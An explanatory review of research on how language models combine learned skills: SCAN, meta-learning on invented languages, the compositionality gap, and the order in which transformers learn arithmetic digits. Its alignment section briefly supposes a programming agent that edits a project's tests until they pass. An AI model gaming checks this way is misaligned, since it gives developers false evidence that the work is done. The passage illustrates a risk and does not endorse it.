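# How reliably language models combine learned skills, and what this means for alignment

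## What combining skills means and how reliability is measured

In research on language models, compositionality is how well a model combines skills it learned separately. A model may be able to do each of two tasks but still fail at a job that needs both. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in late 2024. A virtual fitness coach awards a "social" medal for every sports event with at least 20 active athletes. One user has jogged alone each morning for a week, played two semi-professional soccer matches, played basketball four times and run the London marathon once. The model has to work out how many medals the user has earned.

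When the researchers asked only which of these events had at least 20 athletes, the model picked soccer and the marathon, and estimated that a basketball match has about ten players. When they supplied the head-counts and asked only for the number of medals, it correctly answered 3. But when they asked the whole question at once, it answered 7, because it added four medals for basketball, reasoning that one session might contain several matches. So the model could estimate the number of basketball players and could count medals, but it did not apply its estimate properly when deciding which medals to count.

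### Skills and their combinations

A skill is an operation that a model can carry out correctly on its own, such as adding two digits or recalling a fact. Composition means using skills together so that one depends on another or constrains it. The simplest kind is a chain, written g(f(x)), which applies f to the input x and then applies g to the result. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) uses tasks of this form. For example, if f adds 100 and g doubles, 922 becomes 1022 and then 2044. A model that doubles first and then adds 100 gets 1944, even though it performed both operations correctly.

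Skills can also apply at the same time. *Learning to Compose Skills* (2017), a paper on agents that learn by trial and error, uses the game Pacman, where the player has to collect food pellets while avoiding ghosts. Alternating between the two works poorly because the ghosts' positions affect which pellet is worth going for. Most real assignments require combining skills both in sequence and at the same time. An AI agent, which is a model that acts through software tools as well as writing text, might search a database and then update a calendar, while respecting its users' limits throughout. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) identifies coordinating such tool calls as the main difficulty, because the output of one determines what should happen next.

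Compositional generalisation is success at combining known skills in ways that did not occur in training. Success means less if the model practised the same combination. *CompoST* (2025), a benchmark for question answering, uses nearly the same definition, the ability to interpret new combinations of known components. Compositional behaviour is a looser idea. The survey *Toward Compositional Behavior* uses a working definition in which a model behaves compositionally if it gets the whole of an input right whenever it gets the parts right. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, point out that this definition leaves out how the model learned. To call a success generalisation, one has to know which parts and combinations the training data contained. They consider such an inventory generally intractable for real-world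 text collections, which is why so much of the research uses small invented languages and synthetic arithmetic.

Combining skills is easily confused with length generalisation and systematicity. Length generalisation means coping with more of the same, such as adding six numbers after practising with three. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, complain that people often conflate it with the ability to make new combinations. Systematicity means that anyone who can handle some combinations of parts can also handle the other combinations of the same parts. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, give the example that anyone who understands "the octopus ate the fish" also understands "the fish ate the octopus". Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) attributed this regularity to structure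 in human mental representations.

### How a model comes by its skills

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's list using information from earlier tokens, and a second component then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

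Training sets the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, usually in stages. In next-token training, the network receives enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection, such as answers that people wrote to demonstrate good behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When a program does the scoring, as it often does in mathematics, the reward may depend only on the final answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* that a higher score after such training does not show which part of the reasoning improved. Developers choose the examples and the rewards,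 but they do not specify how the network should combine skills.

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so an intermediate result such as 1022 stays available in the text. Without a chain of thought, the model has to rely on latent reasoning, which happens inside the network and leaves no written steps. A model can still make mistakes when it reasons in writing, as it did about basketball in the third step of the medal example. Developers can also split a job across several calls to the model. A harness is the program that controls what input each call gets and what happens to its output.

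### Two procedures that fit the same data

Suppose designers train a small model to add two two-digit numbers, but accidentally include only pairs whose units digits add up to 9 or less. The intended composition is the way of combining skills that the designers wanted, here the school method of adding the units, carrying if necessary, then adding the tens. But the model could also add the tens, add the units, and write the two results side by side. Both procedures give 68 for 23 + 45, and they agree on all 4,455 pairs of this kind.

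For 27 + 45, the school method gives 72 and the side-by-side method gives 612. The side-by-side method is wrong for all 3,645 pairs of two-digit numbers that need a carry from the units.

The learned composition is the way the trained model actually combines skills. If it is the side-by-side method, the model adds single digits correctly and puts the results in a sensible order, but it does not carry from the ones column to the tens column. A test on new examples of the same kind as the training data would not expose this fault, because the model would score 100%. Exposing it takes a distribution shift, which is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it is now given. On an even mix of all two-digit pairs, the score drops to 55%.

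Larger training sets do not remove the problem. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, states that infinitely many functions can match a set of training examples and differ on other inputs. Which one a model learns depends on its inductive biases, meaning the preferences that come from its architecture, training algorithm and similar choices. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Shattered Compositionality* that strong performance on familiar data does not guarantee that a model will combine skills robustly, and connect this brittleness to safety.

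How a model reaches its answers matters because the procedure determines its answers on inputs that nobody has checked. For checked inputs, it seems fair to care only whether the answers are right. But right answers are weak evidence about the procedure. Khandelwal and Pavlick distinguish a model that computes f(x) on the way to g(f(x)) from one that goes straight from x to the result, and both can be correct. Vegner and colleagues therefore want researchers to back up behavioural tests by examining the network's internals.

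### Predicting the whole from the parts

For two skills, A and B, let P_A be the share of test inputs on which the model performs A alone correctly, P_B the corresponding share for B, and C the share on which it performs the combination correctly. The notation follows *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), which uses puzzles with strings of digits. Skill A moves the first digit to the end, so 26647378 becomes 66473782. Skill B swaps the digits within each neighbouring pair, which turns that result into 66747328. For C, the model's answer counts as correct only if it is 66747328.

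What value of C should one expect? If errors on the two parts occur independently, and if combining the parts adds no difficulty of its own, then

C = P_A × P_B.

If a model applies each of two skills correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will apply both correctly about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). In general, a job of n steps, each with reliability p, succeeds with probability p^n. A model that is 99% reliable per step would complete a 100-step job without error about 37% of the time. To complete 90% of such jobs without error, it would need to be about 99.9% reliable per step.

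The independence assumption often fails. Hard questions tend to be hard in all their parts, so errors fall on the same items. Alazraki and colleagues tested a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on Bamboogle, a set of two-step factual questions. It got 67.2% of the first parts and 73.6% of the second parts right. The product is 49.5%, but the model got both parts right on 55.2% of the questions, and it also got 55.2% of the combined questions right. C is therefore higher than the product, probably because the model's errors overlap and not because it combines facts better than expected. *When Skills Fail to Compose* also uses the product as its reference value, with the caveat that its test ignores dependence between results on the same inputs.

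Uneven difficulty also means that models can complete more long jobs than p^n would give. Suppose that steps never fail in half of all jobs, and succeed 98% of the time in the other half. Average reliability is still 99% per step, but the model completes about 57% of hundred-step jobs, compared with the 37% given by p^n. Models can also notice and repair mistakes, which raises the completion rate further. But a step may be harder in the middle of a long job than when tested by itself, and then p^n is too optimistic.

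The assumption hardly matters when both skills are nearly perfect. If each fails on 5% of inputs, the failures together cover at most 10%, however they overlap, so both skills succeed on at least 90%. If C is only 0.75, the overlap between errors cannot explain the shortfall, and something must be going wrong when the model combines the skills.

### The compositionality gap

A more direct method than using the product is to count, question by question, how often the model gets every part right. Ofir Press and colleagues (2022) take this approach with the compositionality gap, which is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong even though it answers every part correctly.

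Later papers calculate the gap in different ways, so their numbers are not interchangeable. For example, a model might get both parts right on 90 of 100 combined questions, then answer 75 of those 90 correctly as a whole and 15 incorrectly. On the other ten, it misses a part but still gets the whole right four times, by luck or by another route. Khandelwal and Pavlick divide the 15 failures by all 100 questions, which gives 15%. *Composition Collapse* (2026), a paper on factual knowledge and reasoning, divides them by the 90 questions whose parts were all right, which gives 17%. Alazraki and colleagues subtract C, which is 79% here, from the 90% with both parts right, which gives 11 points. The subtraction is the easiest version to compute from a published table and probably the easiest to misread, since questions answered correctly despite a missed part shrink the gap and can even make it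 negative.

On AgentCoMa's 180 test questions, Llama 3.3 70B, the model from the medal example, got 93.9% of the first parts and 96.1% of the second parts right. It got both parts right on 90.0% of the questions, almost exactly the product of those two rates, and the combined question right on 73.3%, a difference of 16.7 points. It had both parts right on 162 questions and the combined answer right on 132, so at least 30 of the 162, or 19%, must be failures of combination.

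The accuracy of any such figure depends on how well the parts were tested. Wang and colleagues use a stricter measure of the gap for mathematics problems. They give the model an outline of the intermediate steps and their answers, and count a problem only if the model can solve each of these steps alone but still fails the whole problem. Depending on the model, 33% to 48% of problems met this description, in a set the researchers had picked to bring out such failures. Removing problems with apparent grading errors lowered the range to 24% to 37%. The researchers credit a model with a step if one of eight attempts succeeds, which is a generous standard for having a skill. They also do not test the final step alone, because that would give away the answer, so a model that simply cannot do the final step would be counted as failing to combine steps.

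### Why composition bears on alignment

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend, including in situations that training did not cover. Such situations will always exist, because even a hundred skills make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, too many for developers to train on them all. So alignment depends on composition, which means a model has to apply what it learned about acceptable behaviour to tasks it never practised. UK AISI calls the corresponding problem a failure of learning, in which a model does well on its training objective but acts unsafely in a different setting, for example after the inputs shift.

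Suppose an assistant refuses to reveal customers' home addresses in chat and also writes good summaries of spreadsheets. Its makers turn it into an agent, and a manager tells it to summarise the order book and send the result to a supplier. If the summary contains addresses, the safety rule has failed to combine with the new task. Separate tests of the rule and of the summaries would not have revealed the problem, because P_A and P_B are both high. The important measure is C, the share of jobs that the agent does well and within the rule. Violations are more likely in longer jobs. An agent that respects a rule in 99% of its actions, with independent errors, breaks it at least once in 63% of 100-action jobs.

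Successful composition can also do harm. Suppose a programming agent has learned that a job counts as finished once the tests pass, and has also learned to edit any file in a project. Each lesson is harmless by itself, but together they let the agent take a shortcut by editing the tests until they pass. No designer intended this combination, and an agent that is better at combining skills may be more likely to find it. A small compositionality gap is therefore desirable only for combinations that somebody wants. Developers would like C to be as low as possible for unwanted combinations, but they can hardly measure C for a combination they have not thought of.

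## Following new combinations of invented commands

Researchers argued about whether neural networks could combine skills systematically long before language models existed. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn criticised the idea that the mind is a network of simple units that learns associations from examples. They started from the systematicity of human thought, as in the two sentences about the octopus and the fish. A system that works with symbols represents both sentences as structures with the same three parts and applies the same operations to every structure of that shape, so if it can handle one sentence it can handle the other. An associative network has no such structure built in, so training might teach it to handle both sentences or only one.

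Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, stress that Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed only that nothing in the design of associative networks guarantees systematic behavior, though the networks may still show it. This is easily mistaken for the stronger claim that neural networks cannot behave systematically, which a single systematic network would refute. Refuting the weaker claim would also require showing why the network had to behave that way. The weaker claim is the one that matters for alignment, because developers want assurance about inputs that nobody has checked.

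### The SCAN commands

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced an invented language for testing networks, called SCAN. It has 13 words and 20,910 commands, and each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. For example:

jump opposite left and walk thrice → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

"Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, and "thrice" means acting three times.

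Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the usual choice for machine translation. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. After training on only 4% of the commands, one network still got about 93% of new ones right.

The networks did much worse when the test commands differed from the training commands in a systematic way. After training on commands that took up to 22 actions, the best network correctly carried out only 20.8% of commands that took 24 to 48. Telling it how long each answer should be raised this to 60.2%, so stopping at the wrong point explained only some of its errors.

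Another test addresses Fodor and Pylyshyn's point more directly. The training set contains "jump" only by itself, but includes the other verbs in all kinds of commands, such as "walk twice" and "run and look". The network then has to carry out commands like "jump twice". This should be trivial for anyone who has worked out that "X twice" means doing X two times. Baroni's review *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports that recurrent networks were 12.5% accurate when they needed systematic rules of this kind, compared with 100% on the random test.

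Vegner and colleagues explain the contrast using Hadley's 1994 distinction between weak and strong systematicity. A learner has weak systematicity if it can handle new combinations of familiar words, provided it has already seen each word in the same grammatical position. It has strong systematicity if it can also handle words in positions where it has never seen them. The "jump" test requires strong systematicity, while the random test probably requires only the weak kind, because even a small sample of SCAN contains nearly every short phrase in every place it can occur.

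Passing the "jump" test would not prove that a model combines skills systematically either. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation, and according to Vegner and colleagues, simple modelling tricks can produce good scores without any systematicity. Dessì and Baroni reported in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) that convolutional networks, which process groups of neighbouring words together, did better than recurrent ones. But the convolutional networks' mistakes were unsystematic, which *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) takes as a sign that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

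### Practice on many small languages

The training commands do not actually prove that "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, since "jump" could be an irregular verb. People assume that a new verb works like the others. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to train a network to make the same assumption, by having it learn a great many small languages. They call the method meta-learning for compositionality. It works in episodes:

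1. A program makes up a small language. Some invented words stand for colours, so "dax" might mean RED. Other words are functions, which might repeat the words before them or swap the words on either side. The network never sees these rules, which form the hidden grammar of the episode.
2. The program writes 14 support examples, each of which pairs a command with the correct sequence of colours. It also writes ten queries, which are new commands in the same language.
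3. The network, a standard transformer, receives the support examples together with one query and outputs a sequence of colours.
4. The training algorithm compares this output with a target answer and adjusts the weights.
5. The next episode uses a new language, in which "dax" may mean something else.

Since the meanings keep changing, memorising them doesn't help, and the network has to work them out from the support examples. The researchers freeze the weights after training, so anything the network then learns about a new language must come from the 14 examples it is given.

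Lake and Baroni gave the same kind of task to 25 people, who answered 80.7% of the queries correctly. The network averaged 82.4% when the researchers sampled its answers according to the probabilities it assigned them. When it always gave its most probable answer, the network from the best of ten training runs answered every query correctly. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating a command word by word as if it contained no functions. Lake and Baroni had trained it to do this by replacing some target answers with typical human errors. On SCAN, a variant of the method brought the error rate below 1%, including on the "jump" test. Lake and Baroni concluded that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

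### How far the practice reaches

Willkomm and colleagues dispute this conclusion. They distinguish three levels of evidence that a model has learned to combine parts by rule:

- **Benchmark evidence** is high accuracy on a standard test set, whose items usually resemble the training data.
- **Behavioural evidence** is continued success when researchers deliberately vary the structure of the commands, for example their length or the form of the rules.
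- **Grammar-level evidence** would be an explicit grammar that researchers recover from the network's internal computations and that accounts for its answers.

They trained their own copy of Lake and Baroni's transformer and collected the first two kinds of evidence for it. It answered 95.2% of 2,000 new benchmark queries correctly. Each of the benchmark's 200 languages has three function rules, but in 178 of the languages the same three kinds of rule had already occurred together in training. Only one language contained a kind of rule that was absent from training. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether the network can put new words into familiar structures.

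Accuracy fell as commands got longer. The transformer got 98.4% of two-word queries right but only 64.5% of eight-word queries, although its training had included commands of up to eight words. It could still reproduce at least 99% of the support examples at these lengths. Accuracy also fell when the researchers changed only the query's length and kept the language and support examples fixed. It dropped to 16.3% at nine words, one more than the longest commands in training.

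The effect of changing the form of the rules depended even more on the kind of change. The transformer scored 95% on rules that combined familiar components in new ways, about the same as on familiar rules. In the training languages, function words always came after their first argument. When the researchers put one before a single argument, accuracy fell to 45%, although the support examples demonstrated the new rule just as often. Every basic word in training also stood for exactly one colour. The researchers made up languages in which a word such as "dax" meant BLUE YELLOW, and showed that word only inside longer commands. In 328 of these languages, the transformer reproduced all 14 support examples, so it used the two-colour meaning correctly in longer commands, but it answered with a single colour every time it was given the word alone.

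The most striking result concerns chains of two familiar rules. Suppose that "dax" means RED, "wif" GREEN, "lug" BLUE and "zup" YELLOW. The function word "fep" swaps whatever stands on its two sides, and "kiki" leaves the order as it is. The query is

dax fep wif kiki lug fep zup

In this language, the hidden grammar groups the words as (dax fep (wif kiki lug)) fep zup. The innermost part, "wif kiki lug", gives GREEN BLUE. Swapping this with "dax" gives GREEN BLUE RED, and swapping the result with "zup" gives YELLOW GREEN BLUE RED.

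The researchers also split such queries into two parts. They asked for the inner expression by itself, and then for the last step, with the correct inner result already spelled out in basic words. Over 5,000 queries of this form, the transformer did as follows:

| Query | Correct answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| dax fep wif kiki lug | GREEN BLUE RED | 100% |
| wif lug dax fep zup | YELLOW GREEN BLUE RED | 98.8% |
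| dax fep wif kiki lug fep zup | YELLOW GREEN BLUE RED | 0% |

If combining the parts added no difficulty, the transformer should have got about 98.8% of the full queries right, but it got none right. About 80% of the time it reversed all the colours, giving YELLOW BLUE GREEN RED, as if "kiki" were another "fep".

Asking for the parts separately does remove one step, grouping the words of a seven-word command, and the model may be going wrong at that step. Lake and Baroni had also released a version trained without the human-like errors, and it failed on all these queries too. But 54% of its answers would have been correct if the two rules had applied in the opposite order of priority, and another 36% matched some other grouping. Willkomm and colleagues had checked that the support examples allowed only one correct answer, so the language was not ambiguous. Nobody has tried these queries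 on people, so we don't know whether they would do better.

Lake and Baroni had said that they expected the method to work only when a new episode came from the same distribution as the training episodes. Nine-word commands, function words in new places and two-colour words all fall outside that distribution. Willkomm and colleagues accept that Lake and Baroni predicted failures there, but argue that the decline between two and eight words and the failure on chains are different, because the lengths and kinds of rule involved all occurred in training.

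Lake and Baroni could answer that a type of query can fall within the range of the training data and still be poorly represented in it. About 69% of the training queries had only two to four words, and 76.5% used at most one function. More practice on longer chains might well fix this particular failure. Willkomm and colleagues respond that such practice would add one more familiar structure without giving the network the ability to derive new ones, though they leave open whether broader training would remove the failure or only move it elsewhere. I think their evidence is enough to show that the training method does not guarantee systematic behaviour, because success depends so much on how often a network has practised a structure. Results from these small transformers don't show what a much larger model with broader practice would do.

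### What the training data must cover

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) give evidence that a network can handle combinations it hasn't practised. They trained multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks without attention, on tasks that mix a few components from a larger stock. Each component is a grid of numbers, and a task uses the sum of several grids to turn inputs into outputs. With 16 components, mixed up to three at a time, the networks' predictions explained 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs on mixtures left out of training. Larger networks did better, given enough data, and the number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

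Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can represent the general solution using a number of neurons that grows linearly with the number of components. Memorising every mixture would take exponentially more neurons. This may explain why larger networks did not memorise the training tasks, but the proof does not show that training will find the general solution.

Scale helped only when the training tasks covered the components well enough, which meant that every component had to appear and no group of components could always appear separately from the rest. Suppose components 1 to 8 mix only with each other, and so do components 9 to 16. Several rules for mixing would then fit all the training data but give different results for mixtures that cross the two groups. The two ways of adding 23 and 45 in the previous section pose the same problem. In the experiments, making some components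 especially common did no harm, but making some rare lowered accuracy noticeably. SCAN's "jump" test violates the condition about separate groups, because "jump" never occurs with any other word in training.

*Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can also succeed with very few combinations if it writes out its steps. In the main experiment, each task has a secret set of positions in a string of zeros and ones. The answer is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones at those positions, and 0 otherwise. The transformer must infer the positions from some solved examples. If they are 1, 3 and 4, the string 10110 has three ones there, so the answer is 1. A chain of thought gives the running result after each position, here 1, 0, 1.

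With 15-digit strings and seven secret positions, there are 6,435 such tasks. After training on about 122 of them with the steps written out, the transformer was over 95% accurate on the others. In a smaller version of the experiment, transformers that had to answer directly did only slightly better than chance, however many tasks they trained on. The steps help because they let the model identify one of 15 positions at a time instead of picking the right set from all possible sets at once.

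The choice of training tasks still mattered. In a version with ten digits and three secret positions, the researchers removed every task that used positions 4 and 6 together from training. The transformer scored 96.2% on the removed tasks. When they instead removed only the tasks with 5 as the second secret position, leaving those with 5 as the first or third, it scored 45.6% on the removed tasks, no better than guessing. In Hadley's terms, the transformer had weak but not strong systematicity, even with written steps.

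There is also evidence that a larger model does not make up for missing data. In *COGITAO* (2025), a set of visual puzzles, two kinds of transformer showed no noticeable improvement on new combinations when their size increased from 1 million to 25 million parameters, with 100,000 training examples for each setting. Redhardt and colleagues found that size helps when there is enough data. The *COGITAO* result doesn't flatly contradict this, but it suggests that "enough" can mean a lot of data. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) measured how much data models need for two-step tasks as the vocabulary grows. Doubling the vocabulary multiplied the required data by between four and five, both for a model with 68 million parameters and for one with 1.5 billion.

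Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, question whether many successes on "unseen" combinations involve any composition. They trained small transformers to apply chains of simple functions to six-letter strings. One function keeps only the vowels, and another returns the most frequent letter. Suppose a model is trained to keep the vowels and then return the most frequent letter, and is tested on the reverse order. For "banana", the familiar chain gives "aaa" and then "a". The new chain gives "a" at the first step, and the second step leaves it unchanged. The two chains agree whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel, so a model can often pass the test by doing what it already did in training. Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence.

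Models that had learned only from final answers succeeded mostly on test chains that had equivalents in training. They got 70% of the test items right when every test chain had an equivalent in training, and 4% when none did. This result depends on defining new chains strictly, so that two chains count as equivalent if they agree on as little as 1% of inputs. When the researchers required agreement on 95% of inputs, the "new" chains included many near-copies of old ones, and accuracy on them was 84%. In another experiment, each function was a random lookup table, so no two chains did the same thing. Models that answered directly then scored zero, even on chains of two functions.

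Models that had learned to write out each step did far better, with near-perfect accuracy on new chains of the same length as in training. But they depended on what Pruthi and colleagues call module coverage, which is how well the training data shows each function in the same positions, and next to the same neighbours, as in the test. Accuracy fell steadily as this coverage decreased, with or without written steps. The results of Abedsoltan and colleagues are consistent with this. Those of Redhardt and colleagues are harder to reconcile with it, because their networks answered directly and still succeeded. A likely reason is that their components simply add up, so no component needs the output of another. Exact equivalence cannot be the reason, since their definition requires every mixture to compute a different function.

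The same effect seems to occur in a larger model. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of short programs. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data contained other programs that did the same job, but only slightly when it did not. Replacing the functions' names with random strings did not change this pattern. But real programs differ in many ways, and the researchers do not claim that equivalence between programs is the only cause.

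Safety training probably has the same coverage problem. A privacy rule practised only in chat, like the one about home addresses in the previous section, is much like "jump". Testing the model on new tasks may not reveal the problem. If the safe action in a new task is the same as in a practised one, the model can pass without applying the rule to anything new.

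## Learning the parts of arithmetic in an unexpected order

Many of the failures on invented commands came from gaps in the training data. Researchers can close such gaps in arithmetic, because a program can generate as many correct sums as they want. They can then watch which parts of the task a network learns first. The school method starts with the units, but Zhao and colleagues found that small transformers mostly learn the columns in the opposite order. They call it shattered compositionality when a model learns the parts of a task in reverse or at the same time, instead of building each part on the one before.

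### Sums of four numbers

Zhao and colleagues trained a transformer with 10 million weights, using a small open-source program called NanoGPT. Each training example is a line of text such as

349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740

The four inputs are random whole numbers from 0 to 999. The network reads and writes one character at a time, and has to give the answer without any written steps. In a second version of the experiment, the answer is reversed:

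349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 0471

The plain format is awkward because the model has to write the 1 before it has added the lower columns, any of which might produce a carry. In the reversed format, it can add the units first (9 + 2 + 2 + 7 = 20), write 0 and carry 2 to the tens. Zhao and colleagues therefore expected the reversed format to be easier to learn, as earlier researchers had argued.

Error rates at each of the four places, measured throughout training, showed that the model learned the thousands digit first in both formats, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. Learning took much longer in the reversed format. So for a good part of the training, a model using that format wrote the units digit first and got it wrong, then got the higher digits right.

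The model's answers were close to the correct sum long before they were exact. The errors followed a bell curve around zero that narrowed during training, spanning several hundred in the first 2,000 steps, about 100 around step 10,000 and about 20 around step 60,000. This looks more like refining an estimate of the sum than learning to carry.

The order stayed the same when the researchers used other random seeds, summed only two numbers, reversed the digits of the inputs, or wrote the answer in a scrambled order such as hundreds, thousands, units, tens. Changing the network itself had more effect. With two other common position encodings, the model learned the higher places in the same order but still had not learned the units after 2 million steps. In a network where earlier tokens can also attend to later ones, the model was at first worse at the units than at the tens, but eventually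 became better at them.

Learning from the top digit down is evidently common in small transformers, but results from other groups are mixed. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that small transformers learning multi-digit addition can predict the final carry, which is the top digit of the sum, while still getting harder digits wrong. But Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers and found that it learned the units digit much faster than the others, which they attribute to the units needing no carry. Both their network and the numbers it added differ from those of Zhao and colleagues, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

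### Multiplication from both ends

When Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to multiply a 40-digit number by a single digit, the models learned the product's digits from both ends at once, in one sequence down from the highest digit and another up from the units. The same happened with 50-digit numbers and when the product's digits were written in other orders. Qiu and colleagues also found that models multiplying five-digit numbers by one digit learned the first and last digits of the product fastest.

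The digits at either end of a product are easier because they depend on less of the input. In the product of two four-digit numbers, the units digit depends on only one pair of input digits, while the thousands digit depends directly on four pairs and on everything carried from the right.

In some experiments, the model never learns the middle digits. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. It learned the units and tens, then the top digit, then the hundreds, but never the four digits in between, so it got fewer than 1% of the products right. A 12-layer model did no better. The two-layer model could represent a solution, however, because it learned the whole task when the researchers added a training signal that rewarded it for tracking the running total at each place.

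An even smaller change, putting a space between neighbouring digits, also helped. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) found that it raised the share of products their transformer got entirely right from 1% to 89%. They suggest that each space gives the network a position where it can work out the next digit without also having to represent the last one. The 89% is the best of three runs, and they trained the version without spaces only once, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

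Satariyan and colleagues also warn against taking middling accuracy as a sign that the model is "halfway done". Their model got the outer digits right while it still made errors in the middle ones. A model that always gets six of the eight digits right can score close to zero if only fully correct products count. Once it learns the remaining two, its score jumps, although it already had most of the skill.

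### Why the top digit comes first

Zhao and colleagues explain the order using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another. For two quantities X and Y, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where p stands for probability and the sum runs over all pairs of values. If X and Y are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y), so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is zero too. If Y is a copy of a fair coin toss X, it is one bit.

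Conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z), measures how much X helps to predict Y for someone who already knows Z. It can be positive even if I(X; Y) is zero. For example, if X and Z are the results of tossing two fair coins and Y is whether they match, X alone doesn't help to predict Y, but someone who already knows Z can work out Y from X.

Single digits in a sum behave like the first coin. Suppose the first of the four numbers ends in 9. The other three units digits are random, so the last digit of their total is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. Adding 9 changes that digit, but all ten outcomes remain equally likely. The same is true for any digit in place of 9. Even three of the four units digits give no information about the units digit of the answer, although all four determine it.

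The thousands digit is different, because large inputs make large sums. The sum reaches 3,000 about 14% of the time when the first number starts with 9, but only about once in 25,000 sums when the first number is below 100. A model can therefore improve its predictions of the thousands digit using just one input digit.

To state the general result, let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the hundreds, tens and units digits of one input, and let e₀, e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the digits of the answer from the thousands down. Let kᵢ be the carry out of column i, so that k₃ is the carry from the units to the tens. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for uniformly random inputs and for i and j from 1 to 3,

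- I(aᵢ; e₀) > 0
- I(aᵢ; eⱼ) = 0
- I(aᵢ; eᵢ | kᵢ) > 0

Every input digit gives some information about the thousands digit of the answer, but none gives any by itself about the three lower digits. If the carry out of a column is known, however, an input digit in that column does give information about the answer digit there. For example, suppose the hundreds column produces no carry, so its total is at most 9. If a₁ is 9, everything else in the column must be 0 and e₁ must be 9, but if a₁ is 0, e₁ could be any digit.

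This suggests that the model learns the digits from left to right. It starts with the thousands digit, the only one with a signal from single input digits. The thousands digit is the carry out of the hundreds column, so learning it gives the model a signal for the hundreds digit. To get the hundreds digit exactly right, the model needs the carry out of the tens column, which gives it a signal for the tens digit, and so on down to the units.

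The theorem describes the training data, so it doesn't prove that a network must learn in this order. For the steps below the hundreds, the explanation also assumes that the network represents the carry internally, because the hundreds digit of an answer does not reveal the carry that went into it. Zhao and colleagues calculate that I(a₂; e₂ | e₁) is zero, but they did not look for an internal representation of the carry. They estimated the mutual information between input digits and the model's predictions, and found that it rose to the level in the training data just as the error at each place fell. This is weak evidence for the explanation, since a model that starts predicting a digit correctly would reproduce its statistics however it had learned to do so.

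Stronger evidence comes from experiments that interfere with training. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit of every training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3, the model using the plain format did no better than chance on any lower digit. When they scrambled the hundreds digit in the reversed format, the model never learned the units, and its error rate on the tens stayed above 20%. Scrambling the units did not stop it from learning the higher places.

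Random answers might disrupt training by adding noise. To rule this out, the researchers kept all the answers correct but gave the model no feedback on the thousands digit. They used the reversed format, so the model still had to add the units, then the tens, then the hundreds, carrying as it went. After 800,000 steps, it was still wrong about 90% of the time on each of these digits, no better than guessing. This model needed practice on the thousands digit to learn the lower digits, even though the school method works them out without it.

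Some results do not fit a strict order in which each step depends on the one before. In the reversed format, the model still learned the units when the researchers scrambled the tens. The one-layer network of Qiu and colleagues learned the units first, although a single units digit gives no information there either. So a network can sometimes learn a pattern that depends on several digits at once, though this is harder when the individual digits give no information. Models face a similar problem in the odd-or-even task of Abedsoltan and colleagues, where those that had to answer directly did little better than chance.

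### Skills that get in each other's way

Learning in an odd order matters less if the finished model combines its skills properly, and with addition it mostly does. Zhao and colleagues took models that had learned the columns in reverse order and were more than 97% accurate on ordinary sums, then tested them on unusually hard ones, such as those with the largest possible carry in every column. Accuracy on these was above 99.9% for two numbers and 95.2% for four, a modest loss.

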